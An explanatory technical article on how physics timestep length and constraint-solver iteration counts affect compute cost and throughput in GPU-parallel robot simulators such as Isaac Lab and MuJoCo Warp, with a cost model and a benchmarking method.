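# The compute and time cost of small timesteps and extra solver iterations in GPU-parallel robot simulation

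## How a GPU-parallel simulator advances time

A GPU-parallel robot simulator computes the motion of thousands of copies of a robot at once on one graphics processor (GPU). It is mainly used for reinforcement learning, in which a policy, usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, improves through trial and error. The simulator advances time in steps of a few milliseconds, called timesteps. At each timestep, it estimates the forces between touching bodies and refines the estimate over a limited number of iterations. The user chooses the length of the timestep and the number of iterations. Shorter timesteps and more iterations usually bring the simulated motion closer to real physics, but they make each simulated second take longer to compute.

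### Why thousands of environments share one GPU

An untrained policy moves almost at random, and a single trial reveals very little about which movements earned the reward, so training needs an enormous number of trials. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier projects that ran their simulations on ordinary processors (CPUs). One used almost 30,000 CPU cores to train a robot to solve a Rubik's Cube. The other took 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs to teach a robot hand to turn a cube to a given orientation. Isaac Gym, the NVIDIA simulator that the paper introduced, reached similar performance on the cube-turning task in about an hour on one GPU.

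Part of that gain comes from keeping the whole loop of physics, observations, rewards and learning on the GPU, which avoids moving large amounts of data to and from the CPU. The rest comes from parallelism. A GPU performs many small calculations at once, and one robot is far too little work to fill it. Makoviychuk and colleagues write that filling it takes many thousands of objects. Users therefore run *parallel environments*, independent copies of the scene that the GPU advances together. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a single scene can run ten times slower in the simulator's JAX-based GPU version than in the ordinary CPU version.

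The simulator runs many environments in parallel, but it must compute the physics updates within each environment in order, because each update starts from the positions that the previous one produced. Successive passes over the contact forces must also run in order. The GPU may therefore have idle capacity for extra environments, but it can't use that capacity to run extra updates at the same time as earlier ones.

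### One control step of a walking robot

If a four-legged robot's policy chooses a new action 50 times a second, the *control step*, the interval between two policy actions, is 20 ms. That is often too long for a single physics update, since a foot can land and start to slip in that time. *Simulation Tuning*, a page of Isaac Gym's documentation, recommends timesteps generally under 1/50 s and notes that stable physics often needs more frequent updates than control does.

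The simulator therefore makes several physics steps per control step. The *physics timestep* is the length of simulated time that one update of the physics covers, here 5 ms. *Decimation* is the number of physics steps per control step, here four. With four solver passes in each physics step, the timeline looks like this:

```
simulated time   0 ms       5 ms       10 ms      15 ms      20 ms
                 |          |          |          |          |
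policy           action A (unchanged for 20 ms) ------------> action B
physics steps    |  step 1  |  step 2  |  step 3  |  step 4  |
solver passes    | 1 2 3 4  | 1 2 3 4  | 1 2 3 4  | 1 2 3 4  |
```

The solver passes take real time but no simulated time. All four of them refine the forces for the same 5 ms.

For a walking robot the action is typically a target angle for each joint. A simple controller converts it into a motor torque:

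torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed gains. The target stays the same for the full 20 ms, while the torque changes from one physics step to the next as the leg moves.

The simulator then computes where every link of the robot is and searches for shapes that touch or nearly touch. This search, called collision detection, produces a list of contact points. Some bodies may already overlap, and the depth of the overlap between two bodies is called their *penetration*.

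From the contacts and joints the simulator assembles a set of constraints: the floor may push a foot but not pull it, friction may not exceed a limit that depends on how hard the foot presses, a knee may not bend past its stop. In the notation of MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, the motion has to satisfy

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here M is the robot's inertia, a the joint accelerations, c the effect of gravity and the robot's own motion, τ the motor torques and other applied forces, and f the constraint forces. The matrix J converts between joint motion and motion at the contact points. At the start of a step, only a and f are unknown, and a follows directly from f. PhysX, the engine in Isaac Gym, arranges the algebra differently but must also solve for f.

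Finding f is hard because the contacts affect one another. More force under one foot tips the body and changes the load on the other three, which changes how much friction each can supply. The *constraint solver* is the part of the simulator that finds the forces keeping bodies apart, joints together and friction within its limits. It starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes, each called a *solver iteration*. If the solver stops too early, the forces do not fully enforce these constraints, and a loaded foot may keep sinking slightly.

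PhysX uses two kinds of iteration. Position iterations do most of the solving, and *Simulation Tuning* advises users whose solver fails to converge to increase only the number of these. Velocity iterations remove some of the energy that correcting penetrations adds, but they make contacts softer. In MuJoCo's solvers, each iteration finds a direction in which to change the current solution, then tests how far to move in that direction. Each test is called a *line-search iteration*.

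After solving for the forces, the simulator integrates, moving the state forward by the physics timestep h. In the simplest usable scheme, the new velocity is the old velocity plus h × a, and the new position is the old position plus h × the new velocity. This treats the acceleration a as constant throughout the step, which introduces an error that shrinks with h. Isaac Gym's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrate this with a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size. Starting from 1, it should reach 2.718 after one unit of time. A single step of the crudest method gives 2, and two half-length steps give 2.25. Simulators use better methods, but their error still depends on step length.

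The second physics step then begins with newly computed torques and a new collision search. After the fourth step, the training code reads the observation (joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt) and computes the reward, for example forward speed minus a penalty for wasted effort. It resets any robot that has fallen, and the policy chooses the next action.

One simulated second of one robot therefore contains 50 actions, 200 physics steps and 800 solver iterations. Halving the timestep to 2.5 ms doubles the physics steps to 400 and the iterations to 1,600. Doubling the iterations per step at 5 ms also gives 1,600 iterations, but with only 200 rounds of collision detection and constraint assembly, which is one reason the two refinements require different amounts of compute.

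*Simulation throughput* is the number of control steps simulated per second of real time, summed over all parallel environments. *Training throughput* is the same count, but the time also includes policy inference (the computation of actions) and policy updates. If 4,096 environments together take 40 ms of real time to complete one control step, simulation throughput is 102,400 control steps per second. Benchmark tools such as MuJoCo's mjx-testspeed count physics steps instead, so published speeds may need converting before they are compared. At a decimation of four, a million physics steps per second equals 250,000 control steps per second.

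### The engines in late 2026

PhysX is NVIDIA's physics engine. Isaac Gym uses it, and the training framework Isaac Lab uses it by default. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes the framework as Isaac Gym's "natural successor". The *Physics Backends* page for Isaac Lab 3.0 rates PhysX as stable, but version 3.0 was still a release candidate in NVIDIA's software catalogue in mid-September 2026.

MuJoCo is a physics engine from Google DeepMind, designed for fast single simulations on a CPU. MuJoCo XLA (MJX) runs it on GPUs and other accelerators through JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. MJX now has two implementations. The documentation recommends the one written in JAX for small scenes and for users who need gradients, and the one based on MuJoCo Warp for everything else.

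NVIDIA and Google DeepMind jointly maintain MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for NVIDIA GPUs. It was officially released with MuJoCo 3.5.0 on February 12, 2026, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog*. It is slower than ordinary MuJoCo at a single step of a single scene, but according to MuJoCo's documentation, it scales better than MJX on nearly every workload.

Newton is an open-source engine that can host several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp. NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research develop it, and the Linux Foundation manages it (NVIDIA, *Newton Physics*). Çelebi (2026) reported the release of version 1.0 in March 2026. Version 6.2.0 of Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's general robot simulator, bundles Newton 1.6.1 (Isaac Sim, *Release notes*). Isaac Lab still labels its Newton support as beta. One of MuJoCo's own constraint solvers is also called Newton, after Newton's method in optimisation.

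### What each simulator calls the settings

The same quantity goes by different names, and the same name can stand for different quantities.

| Simulator | Physics timestep | Physics steps per control step | Solver effort per physics step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | dt ÷ substeps | substeps × calls to simulate() per action | num_position_iterations, num_velocity_iterations |
| Isaac Lab with PhysX | sim.dt | decimation | position and velocity iteration counts |
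| Isaac Lab with Newton and MuJoCo Warp | sim.dt ÷ num_substeps | decimation × num_substeps | iterations, ls_iterations |
| MuJoCo, MJX, MuJoCo Warp | timestep | calls to the step function per action | iterations, ls_iterations |

Isaac Gym's dt is the most confusing, because it is not necessarily the physics timestep. The simulator can divide each dt into equal parts called *substeps*, and the effective timestep is dt divided by the number of substeps. By default, dt is 1/60 s and there are two substeps, so the physics advances by 1/120 s at a time. Isaac Lab with PhysX has no substeps, so its migration guide, *From IsaacGymEnvs*, translates these defaults into a dt of 1/120 s with a decimation of 2.

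Both versions use the same physics timestep, but only decimation lets outside code recompute torques between physics steps. With substeps, Isaac Gym returns results only at the end of the full dt. Isaac Lab's Newton support brings substeps back because, as its *MJWarp Solver* page explains, the framework then doesn't have to process data between updates. The page suggests substeps when the simulator itself computes the joint torques.

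Some training code uses both substeps and decimation. The *Simulator API Reference* for LeggedGym-Ex, a library that trains legged robots, lists dt and substeps among the simulator's parameters and decimation among the robot's control settings. A dt of 5 ms, one substep and a decimation of 4 give the timeline above. The number of physics steps per control step is substeps multiplied by decimation, so comparing two configurations requires both values. Changing substeps to 2 cuts the effective timestep to 2.5 ms and produces eight physics steps per control step, with decimation still at 4.

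Iteration counts are not directly comparable across engines. PhysX's default in Isaac Gym is four position iterations and one velocity iteration. The documentation for the Newton physics engine lists MuJoCo's defaults as 100 iterations and 50 line-search iterations, but these are maximums, and the solver can stop sooner once its answer changes by less than a set tolerance. The engines also use different algorithms. MuJoCo's Newton solver often converges well in just one iteration, so a low count with that solver does not mean the simulation is inaccurate.

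### A foot that sinks into the floor

*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy earns reward through an error in the simulated physics. Reinforcement learning is prone to it because it reinforces any movement that earns reward, even if the movement is physically impossible.

Suppose a robot earns reward for jumping. It presses one foot down hard, and the solver, with too few iterations, computes forces too weak to hold the foot at the surface. A real floor would stop the foot, but in the simulation it sinks at 0.5 m/s for four physics steps of 5 ms and ends up 10 mm below the floor. Then the robot shifts its weight, and the solver can again compute strong enough forces. It removes the whole 10 mm in a single step, which takes an upward speed of 2 m/s. If the foot keeps this speed, it leaves the floor four times as fast as it went in, with sixteen times the kinetic energy, and the motors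 did not supply the extra energy. The robot jumps higher, so a policy that happens to produce this movement will repeat it.

*Simulation Tuning* describes the same sequence, without any learning involved, for dropped objects that overlap another body and then "pop" back up. PhysX lets the user treat the symptom by limiting the *depenetration velocity*, the speed at which the simulator pushes overlapping bodies apart. A limit of 0.5 m/s would spread the correction in the example over 20 ms and remove most of the launch. *Simulation Tuning* gives the default limit as 100 m/s in one place and 5 m/s in another, so it is worth checking which value is in force.

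Finer settings address the cause of penetration. More iterations bring the solver closer to the force that holds the foot up, and a smaller timestep leaves the foot less time to sink before the next correction. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists the timestep and the solver tolerance among the settings that determine which errors a policy can find. It also lists collision shapes and contact softness, which more computation does not improve. Not all penetration is an error, since MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly by design to imitate the give of real materials.

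At a fixed control frequency, a smaller physics timestep means more physics steps in every control step, and more solver iterations make each physics step take longer. This slows every environment throughout training, so the policy gets less experience from the same GPU-hours. MuJoCo's advice for the JAX version of MJX is to lower the solver and line-search iteration counts until the simulation is only just stable, on the grounds that accurate forces matter less when training already adds random variation to the physics. Whether this is a good choice for a given robot depends on how much finer settings would slow the simulation and whether the policy would have exploited the errors they remove.

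## Estimating the cost of a finer setting

The work in a control step falls into three groups, according to how often it repeats. For the whole batch of environments, let c be the time for the work done once per control step (observations, rewards and resets), a the time for each physics step apart from the solver's passes, and b the time for each solver iteration. One control step then takes

T = n(a + kb) + c

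where n is the number of physics steps per control step and k is the number of solver iterations per physics step. Halving the timestep doubles n, and so doubles everything except c. Doubling the iterations doubles only kb.

In PhysX, kb becomes a sum of two terms, one for position iterations and one for velocity iterations. In MuJoCo's solvers, b rises with the number of line-search iterations.

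### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a = 60, b = 4 and c = 40, in arbitrary units of time, and the simulation runs four physics steps per control step and ten solver iterations per physics step. One control step then takes 4 × (60 + 10 × 4) + 40 = 440 units.

| Setting | n | k | Time | Slowdown | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 10 | 440 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Half the timestep | 8 | 10 | 840 | 1.91 | 48% |
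| Twice the iterations | 4 | 20 | 600 | 1.36 | 27% |
| Both | 8 | 20 | 1,160 | 2.64 | 62% |

Slowdown and lost throughput are easy to confuse. Throughput is inversely proportional to T, so the fraction lost is 1 − 1/slowdown. A simulator that runs 100,000 control steps per second at the baseline would run about 52,400 with half the timestep, or about 73,300 with twice the iterations.

Two shares of the baseline time T are enough to predict these ratios, without the individual values of a, b and c. Halving the timestep multiplies the time by 2 − c/T, where c/T is the share spent on per-control-step work (9% here). Doubling the iterations multiplies it by 1 + nkb/T, where nkb/T is the share spent on solver iterations (36%). As long as the formula holds, neither change alone can more than double the time.

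Calculating the shares takes three timings: one at the baseline, one with twice the iterations and one with half the timestep. In the example, the second timing minus the first gives nkb = 160. The third minus the first gives n(a + kb) = 400, which leaves 40 for c. A fourth timing with both changes tests the formula, which predicts 1,160. A very different result means that a or b changed along with the settings, which can happen in several ways on a GPU.

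### What goes into a and b

Some of *a* comes from the user's own code. If a Python function computes the joint torques between physics steps, its running time is part of *a*, and the total time spent on it doubles when *n* doubles. NVIDIA's *Simulation Performance*, a guide to tuning PhysX scenes, warns that Python code called at every physics step can become a bottleneck. Moving that work inside the simulator, as Isaac Lab's substeps allow, reduces the time that a smaller timestep adds.

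The guide also describes how giving each parallel environment its own ground plane inflates *a*. Ground planes are infinite, so each one overlaps the robots in all the other environments, and the collision search has to check all those overlaps. Using one shared plane avoids this.

The size of b depends on the algorithm. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), PhysX runs Gauss-Seidel-type solvers on the GPU, while MJX and MuJoCo Warp run MuJoCo's Newton and conjugate-gradient solvers over many simulations at once. A Gauss-Seidel pass corrects the contacts one after another, each time using the latest values for the rest. This order suits a GPU badly, so GPU versions either update all contacts at once from old values or update in parallel only contacts that share no body. The second method needs several rounds per pass, and more when a body has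 many contacts. PhysX also offers Temporal Gauss-Seidel, which usually needs more computation per iteration but often fewer iterations.

A Newton iteration requires far more computation. In MuJoCo's (2023) solver code for the JAX version of MJX, each iteration builds a square matrix with one row and one column per degree of freedom, then factorises it to find the next search direction. For a humanoid with 35 degrees of freedom and 100 constraint rows, building the matrix takes about 100 × 35² = 122,500 multiplications, while factorising it takes only about 7,000. The number of constraint rows therefore largely determines b for a robot of this size, and many of those rows come from contacts.

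### Small batches and full GPUs

A GPU runs a simulation as a sequence of small programs called kernels, such as one that tests pairs of shapes for contact. The CPU has to launch each kernel, which takes time however little work the kernel does. With few environments, the launches take longer than the arithmetic, and the simulation is *launch-bound*. With enough environments, all the relevant parts of the GPU are busy, and the simulation is *saturated*. Arithmetic or memory traffic then limits the speed, depending on the kernel.

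As a rough model, a kernel takes either a launch time L or N × w, whichever is longer, where N is the number of environments and w is the work time per environment. If L is 10 microseconds and w is 5 nanoseconds (again, invented numbers), the two times are equal at 2,000 environments. A solver iteration made of one such kernel then takes 10 microseconds with either 500 or 2,000 environments, and 40 microseconds with 8,000.

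Extra physics steps and iterations slow a launch-bound simulation too, because they add kernel launches that must run in order. But the user can recover lost throughput by adding environments, which takes almost no extra time. This doesn't work once the GPU is saturated. In *Kamino* (2026), which presents a GPU solver for robots whose links form closed loops, throughput stopped growing at a few thousand parallel environments on an RTX Pro 6000 workstation card. The saturation point differs between robots and GPUs, and the ratio of a to b can change as environments are added. That ratio depends mostly on how many kernels each part launches when the simulation is launch-bound, and on how much work those kernels do when the GPU is saturated. Timings at 64 environments are therefore a poor guide to a training run with 4,096.

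A GPU can be idle much of the time even with 4,096 environments. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid with that many environments on one RTX 4090, and MuJoCo Warp's kernels took only about 11 ms of each 31 ms data-collection step. The rest was spent in gaps between kernel launches and waiting for the CPU.

The usual remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the GPU can replay after a single launch. Chen recorded the policy's computation, the physics, the rewards and the resets in one graph, which cut a full training iteration from 127.5 to 118.5 ms. Recording a graph is slow, though. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MJX with the Warp implementation simulated a humanoid at 2.96 million steps per second when it reused its graph, and at 0.80 million when it recorded a new one at every step.

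Reusing a recorded graph can also spoil a timing test, because a changed option may not take effect until the graph is recorded again, according to MuJoCo's documentation. Someone who raises the iteration limit and times the old graph could wrongly conclude that extra iterations add no time. A similar mistake is possible in PhysX, where a scene can have global limits on iteration counts, and raising one robot's count beyond such a limit would have no effect.

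### Possible and active contacts

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) points out that computation time in the JAX version of MJX grows with the number of possible contacts in the scene, not with the number of active ones. This is because JAX compiles the simulation for arrays of fixed size, so the program must reserve space for every contact that could occur.

In MuJoCo's solver code for MJX, each constraint row carries a marker that is 1 if the constraint is active and 0 if it isn't. The solver multiplies by the marker instead of skipping inactive rows, so it computes the same matrix products for a foot in the air as for a foot on the ground, even though the result for the foot in the air is zero.

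The number of possible contacts grows quickly with the number of collision shapes. A robot with 13 shapes has 78 pairs among its own shapes and 13 with the floor, for a total of 91 before the simulator excludes any. A trotting robot may have only two feet on the ground. Explicitly listing only the four foot-floor pairs would remove the other 87 and reduce both a and b.

According to MuJoCo's documentation, listing only the collisions a task needs can have a dramatic effect on speed. Its example is a humanoid task that resets as soon as the robot starts to fall, so most of the body never needs to collide with the floor. Two experimental settings, max_contact_points and max_geom_pairs, instead cap how many contact points reach the solver and how many pairs reach the detailed collision test. The time saved can be used for a smaller timestep, but leaving out a contact adds an error to the physics.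 For example, if the task lets the robot fall, a knee missing from the list will pass through the floor however small the timestep is.

MuJoCo Warp removes much of this problem, but not all of it. The user reserves space for a maximum number of contacts (nconmax) and of constraint rows per environment (njmax), and both memory and computation grow with these maximums. MuJoCo's documentation advises tuning them before changing the iteration limits. Isaac Lab's documentation warns that setting them too low can lead to missing constraints. The benchmark tool mjwarp-testspeed stops with an error by default when a simulation exceeds these maximums, and it can print the number of contacts and constraints at each step. Newton estimates both maximums from the initial state if the user gives none, and it also uses its estimate if the user's value is smaller, so lowering them there may have no effect.

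The cost of a step also depends on the number of active contacts. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which introduces a competing engine, timed MuJoCo Warp on 512 environments, each with stacks of cubes, capsules and spheres, over 750 steps of 2 ms. MuJoCo Warp's time per step grew with the number of contacts, often more than proportionally, and varied more than the new engine's. The test scene is much more crowded than a robot on flat ground, so the measured curve won't apply to walking. But because the cost depends on contacts, a and b can change during training. Under early policies, the robot falls over and lands on its knees, elbows and torso. A benchmark of a robot standing still has fewer contacts, so it may underestimate the cost.

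### Fixed counts and upper limits

The compute time added by doubling an iteration setting depends on whether the setting is a fixed count or an upper limit. A solver with a fixed count always makes k passes, but one with an upper limit can stop earlier, once its answer meets a tolerance. In that case, k in the formula is the number of passes the solver actually makes. If it usually stops after six, raising the limit from 10 to 20 may add almost no compute time.

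| Simulator | Solver iterations | Line-search iterations |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX | Best treated as a fixed count | None |
| MJX, JAX version | Upper limit | In effect a fixed count |
| MuJoCo Warp, alone or within MJX or Newton | Upper limit | Upper limit, unless ls_parallel is on |

The evidence that PhysX always runs the full number of iterations is indirect. NVIDIA's guide recommends lowering the iteration count to the smallest value that gives acceptable results, because this improves performance a lot. It doesn't mention a tolerance at which the solver stops early, but it doesn't rule one out. The timing with doubled iterations tests this for a given scene. If the time rises by the same amount for each added iteration, the count is fixed in practice.

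In the code for MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo, the solver stops when it reaches the iteration limit, when the last iteration improved the solution by less than the tolerance, or when the gradient is below the tolerance. With a limit of 1, it runs one iteration without checking any of these conditions.

The line search inside each solver iteration also has a stopping test, but JAX runs the loop for its full length and does nothing in the trials that remain after the test is met. This saves work in a single scene but generally not in a batch. According to JAX's documentation, a conditional applied to a whole batch becomes a selection between two results, which generally means computing both. Each trial tests three distances, and the setup tests two more, so a limit of 50, MuJoCo's default, means 152 evaluations in every solver iteration, and a limit of 5 means 17. For users of the JAX version,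 lowering ls_iterations may be the easiest way to reduce compute, provided that the simulation stays stable.

MuJoCo Warp stops its solver once all environments have converged, so iteration limits matter less for its speed than for that of MJX, according to MuJoCo's documentation. Inside a CUDA graph, a loop with a data-dependent stopping condition needs special support. Warp, the GPU programming library that MuJoCo Warp is built on, provides this support from CUDA 12.4 on, and MuJoCo Warp enables the corresponding option by default.

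The line search in MuJoCo Warp can also stop early, unless the user turns on ls_parallel, which tries all the distances at once. Isaac Lab's documentation describes this as faster but somewhat less stable, and suggests raising ls_iterations by about 50% to compensate. A higher ls_iterations in a configuration file with ls_parallel on therefore doesn't indicate a more careful line search.

The solver's tolerance matters as much as its iteration limit. MuJoCo's default tolerance of 10⁻⁸ suits the CPU version, which uses double precision, but GPU simulation normally uses single precision, which carries about seven significant digits. A solver can then get close to the best answer without ever meeting the tolerance, and run every iteration it is allowed. To guard against this, MuJoCo Warp raises any tolerance below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ when it loads a model.

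### Waiting for the slowest environment

Early stopping saves less in a batch than in a single scene, because the solver continues until the last environment has converged. Suppose each environment needs more than ten iterations at 0.1% of physics steps, independently of the others. The chance that all 4,096 environments in a batch finish within ten is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 1.7%, so the batch goes past ten at more than 98% of steps. Real environments aren't fully independent, since robots that start together may all land together, but hard cases still set the batch's iteration count far more often than they occur in any one environment.

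The time an extra pass adds depends on whether the simulator can skip environments that have already converged. The JAX version of MJX repeats the arithmetic for the whole batch on each extra pass and discards the results for converged environments. In a simulator that can skip them, an extra pass takes little more time than its kernel launches.

Suppose ten is an upper limit in the invented example, and the slowest environment converges in six passes at 90% of physics steps and never converges at the other 10%. The average is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 passes. Raising the limit to 20 increases the average to 7.4. If every pass takes the full four units, the control step goes from 382 units to 398, a slowdown of 4%, compared with 36% for a fixed count. If the slowest environment instead failed to converge at every step, the slowdown would be the full 36%. The limit alone does not show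 which case applies, so it is worth logging the number of passes the solver actually makes.

### Warm starting

A solver needs fewer passes if it starts close to the answer. Contact forces on a standing robot hardly change in 5 ms, so the solution from the previous physics step is often a good first guess. Starting from it is called *warm starting*.

MuJoCo's solvers warm-start from the previous step's accelerations. The CPU version and the JAX version of MJX first compare these with the accelerations the robot would have without constraint forces, and start from whichever is better. MuJoCo Warp always starts from the previous accelerations. The two rules differ most after a sudden change, such as a foot leaving the ground, when the previous accelerations may be the worse starting point.

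With warm starting, a smaller timestep adds less computing time than the formula with constant k predicts. Less changes in 2.5 ms than in 5 ms, so each solve starts closer to its answer and may need fewer passes. If the average in the example fell from seven passes to five when the timestep halved, the time would rise from 392 units to 680, a slowdown of 1.73 times instead of 1.90. This saves time only if the solver can stop early. With a fixed number of passes, a better first guess gives more accurate forces in the same time.

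Warm starting helps less when a foot lands, because the previous solution contains no force for the new contact. In a batch of several thousand walking robots, at least one foot lands at almost every physics step. The batch finishes a step only when its slowest robot does, so these landings can cancel much of the time that warm starting saves on the other robots.

Benchmarks that repeatedly solve the same state can give misleading timings. Before version 3.3.6 (September 2025), the CPU version of MuJoCo stored its warm-start values at the end of each solver call, so solving an unchanged state again started from the previous solution. It now stores them at the end of the full step. Timing consecutive steps of a moving robot avoids the problem in any version.

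### Which settings use memory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, smaller timesteps and extra solver iterations need little extra memory. Each physics step overwrites the previous state, and each solver iteration reuses the same working arrays. The learning algorithm stores one entry of experience per control step, so its record stays the same size when the number of physics steps per control step doubles.

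Memory use depends mainly on the number of environments and on the space reserved for contacts and constraints. One of the largest arrays is the matrix J from the equation of motion, which in dense form holds a four-byte number for every combination of environment, constraint row and degree of freedom. For a cluttered scene with a two-armed robot, 136 degrees of freedom, 384 rows and 2,048 environments, MuJoCo's documentation puts the dense matrix at about 408 MB. A sparse format, which stores only the entries that can differ from zero, needs about 84 MB. Measurements in *Kamino* also show memory per environment growing with the size of the constraint problem.

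The memory for MuJoCo Warp's collision search between convex shapes does grow in proportion to an iteration limit, ccd_iterations. This limit is separate from the constraint solver's, and raising it doesn't improve the solver's convergence.

A memory shortage can still make a finer setting slower, because it caps the number of environments. If a GPU is launch-bound at 2,000 environments but has no memory for more, the user can't add environments to make up for a smaller timestep. Reducing njmax and nconmax to what the scene needs frees memory for more environments and shortens every physics step.

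## Measuring the loss of simulation throughput

The time for a physics step or a solver iteration depends on the number of environments and on what the robots are touching, so a reliable slowdown figure has to come from the user's own scene. The usual method is a sweep, which is a series of timed runs in which only the timestep changes, then a series in which only the iteration count changes. A brief search found no published benchmark of a GPU simulator that varies just one of the two settings, and the closest ones change several things at once.

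### A controlled sweep

Suppose the control step lasts 20 ms and the current settings are a 5 ms timestep and four iterations. Six runs make a basic sweep:

| Run | Physics timestep | Physics steps per control step | Iterations per physics step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 ms | 4 | 4 |
| Timestep only | 2.5 ms | 8 | 4 |
| Timestep only | 1.25 ms | 16 | 4 |
| Iterations only | 5 ms | 4 | 8 |
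| Iterations only | 5 ms | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 2.5 ms | 8 | 8 |

Measuring three points in each series also tests the formula's assumption that every physics step takes the same time. If it holds, going from 8 to 16 physics steps adds twice as much time as going from 4 to 8. A smaller increase suggests that the solver needs fewer passes at short timesteps.

The control period is easy to change by accident. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework for MuJoCo Warp in which a single command-line flag changes the simulation timestep. Each control step consists of a set number of physics steps, called the decimation. If a user halves the timestep and leaves the decimation at four, the control period also halves, and the policy acts at 100 Hz instead of 50. The simulator still takes four physics steps per action, so the number of control steps per second of wall-clock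 time barely changes, and the smaller timestep seems not to slow the simulation.

The GPU, driver, software versions, scene, collision shapes, integrator, space reserved for contacts and the way the program calls the simulator should also stay the same throughout. In MuJoCo's test with a humanoid, MuJoCo Warp made 3.35 million physics steps per second on its own and 2.96 million when JAX called it. With identical physics, a third mode, which copies data through extra buffers so that the CUDA graph stays valid, reached 2.67 million, 20% below the first figure.

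The timing itself follows the same pattern for every setting:

```
for each setting:
    build the scene again with this setting
    load the starting states
    run 50 control steps                  (warm-up, untimed)
    wait for the GPU, then start the clock
    run 200 control steps
    wait for the GPU, then stop the clock
    throughput = environments x 200 / elapsed seconds
```

The warm-up keeps compilation and graph recording out of the measurement, and rebuilding the scene ensures that the new setting takes effect. The waits are necessary because the CPU sends work to the GPU and continues before that work finishes. If the timer stops too early, it measures only how fast the CPU issued the work. The wait can be done with `block_until_ready` in JAX or `torch.cuda.synchronize` in PyTorch.

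Repeated runs show how small a slowdown the sweep can detect. Going through the settings once forwards and once backwards helps expose drift, such as a GPU slowing down as it heats up. Scenes with many contacts may need more repeats, because some simulators don't reproduce the same motion twice, and a different motion changes the contacts and can change the timing. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested reproducibility by rolling a ball into a stack of 27 small cubes, with fixed random seeds. In MuJoCo Warp, the cubes' final positions differed between nominally identical runs by about 2 cm on average, the width of one cube. In MJX and Isaac Lab, they didn't differ measurably.

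Each series should cover several environment counts, including the one planned for training, because throughput doesn't always rise smoothly with the count. In the measurements for *Kamino*, the curves for its dense solvers had a sawtooth shape because throughput dropped whenever the work slightly exceeded what the GPU could run at once and the excess needed another round. A planned count of 4,096 may be just past one of these drops, so a few counts on either side of it are worth timing too.

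### Contacts during the test

Many benchmarks send zero actions because this is simple and easy to repeat. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) introduces a simulator for surgical robots and measures its pure stepping speed this way. For a walking robot whose actions are offsets from a default pose, however, zero actions command the joints to hold that pose. A solver with early stopping then finishes quickly, so the test may understate how much time a higher iteration limit adds during training.

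Random actions create more contact. *Kamino* applied random torques to every motor of three robots and drew new ones every half second. The robots soon fell over. Each step averaged 5 to 13 active contacts and 1 to 14 active joint limits, depending on the robot. Random torques test the solver better, but they probably overstate the load from a policy that has already learned to walk.

The most representative option is to save states and actions from early, middle and late in a real training run, then time short replays from those states at each setting. The replays have to be short because the same actions produce different motion at different timesteps, and after a second or two one setting may have more robots on the ground than another. Logging the number of contacts with each timing shows whether the loads stayed comparable.

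A solver that stops early needs to be tested both with early stopping on, to measure the slowdown the user will experience, and with a fixed number of iterations, to measure the time per iteration. *Kamino* uses the second test and always runs 100 iterations of the main solver. MuJoCo Warp has a minimum tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so setting a very low tolerance can't force a fixed number of iterations, and the user has to record how many the solver ran.

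A fast run is useless if the simulation is unstable. According to MuJoCo's documentation, very low iteration limits can stop the solver from converging and make the motion inaccurate or unstable. A sweep that includes coarse settings should therefore check every run for invalid numbers. mjlab can do this automatically and save the last few states so the user can replay the failure.

### Benchmark tools

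For MJX, the command `mjx-testspeed` takes a MuJoCo model file and reports the total simulation time, the physics steps per second and the real-time factor, which is the number of simulated seconds per real second summed over all environments. `mjwarp-testspeed` is the equivalent for MuJoCo Warp. Because both commands run from a model file alone, they leave out rewards, observations and any joint controller in the user's training code. They are therefore better for comparing iteration counts than for predicting how fast the whole environment will run.

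To include that code, the timing loop has to call the environment's step function. At each physics step, mjlab's version applies the motor commands, advances the physics and updates the robot's state. Then, once per control step, it checks for falls, computes rewards, resets robots, applies any pushes and computes observations.

Genesis, an open-source simulator for rigid bodies, soft materials and fluids, has built-in measurements of overall speed and of the share of each step spent on physics. Genesis World's *Profiling simulation performance* recommends starting with these two, then checking whether the GPU sits idle between kernel launches, and finally finding which kernels take the most time. The idle-time check is especially useful in a sweep because, if the GPU is sometimes idle, extra environments could recover some of the lost throughput.

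### Control steps, physics steps and simulated time

A loss of throughput can look like a gain, depending on the unit. The table below applies the invented example from the cost estimate to a simulator that runs 100,000 control steps per second at baseline, with a control step of 20 ms.

| Setting | Control steps per second | Physics steps per second | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 400,000 | 2,000 |
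| Half the timestep | 52,400 | 419,000 | 1,050 |
| Twice the iterations | 73,300 | 293,000 | 1,470 |

When the timestep is halved, the simulator runs 5% more physics steps per second, because the work done once per control step is spread over twice as many physics steps. But the policy gets only about half as much experience per second. Control steps per second is therefore the right measure for a sweep at a fixed control frequency, and the real-time factor is proportional to it.

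Control steps per second can also hide a change. Two simulators may both run at 100,000 control steps per second, one with four physics steps per control step and the other with 16. The second computes 1.6 million physics steps per second, four times as many as the first. Similarly, a new version of a task could seem much faster only because someone doubled its timestep, and comparing physics steps per second would reveal this.

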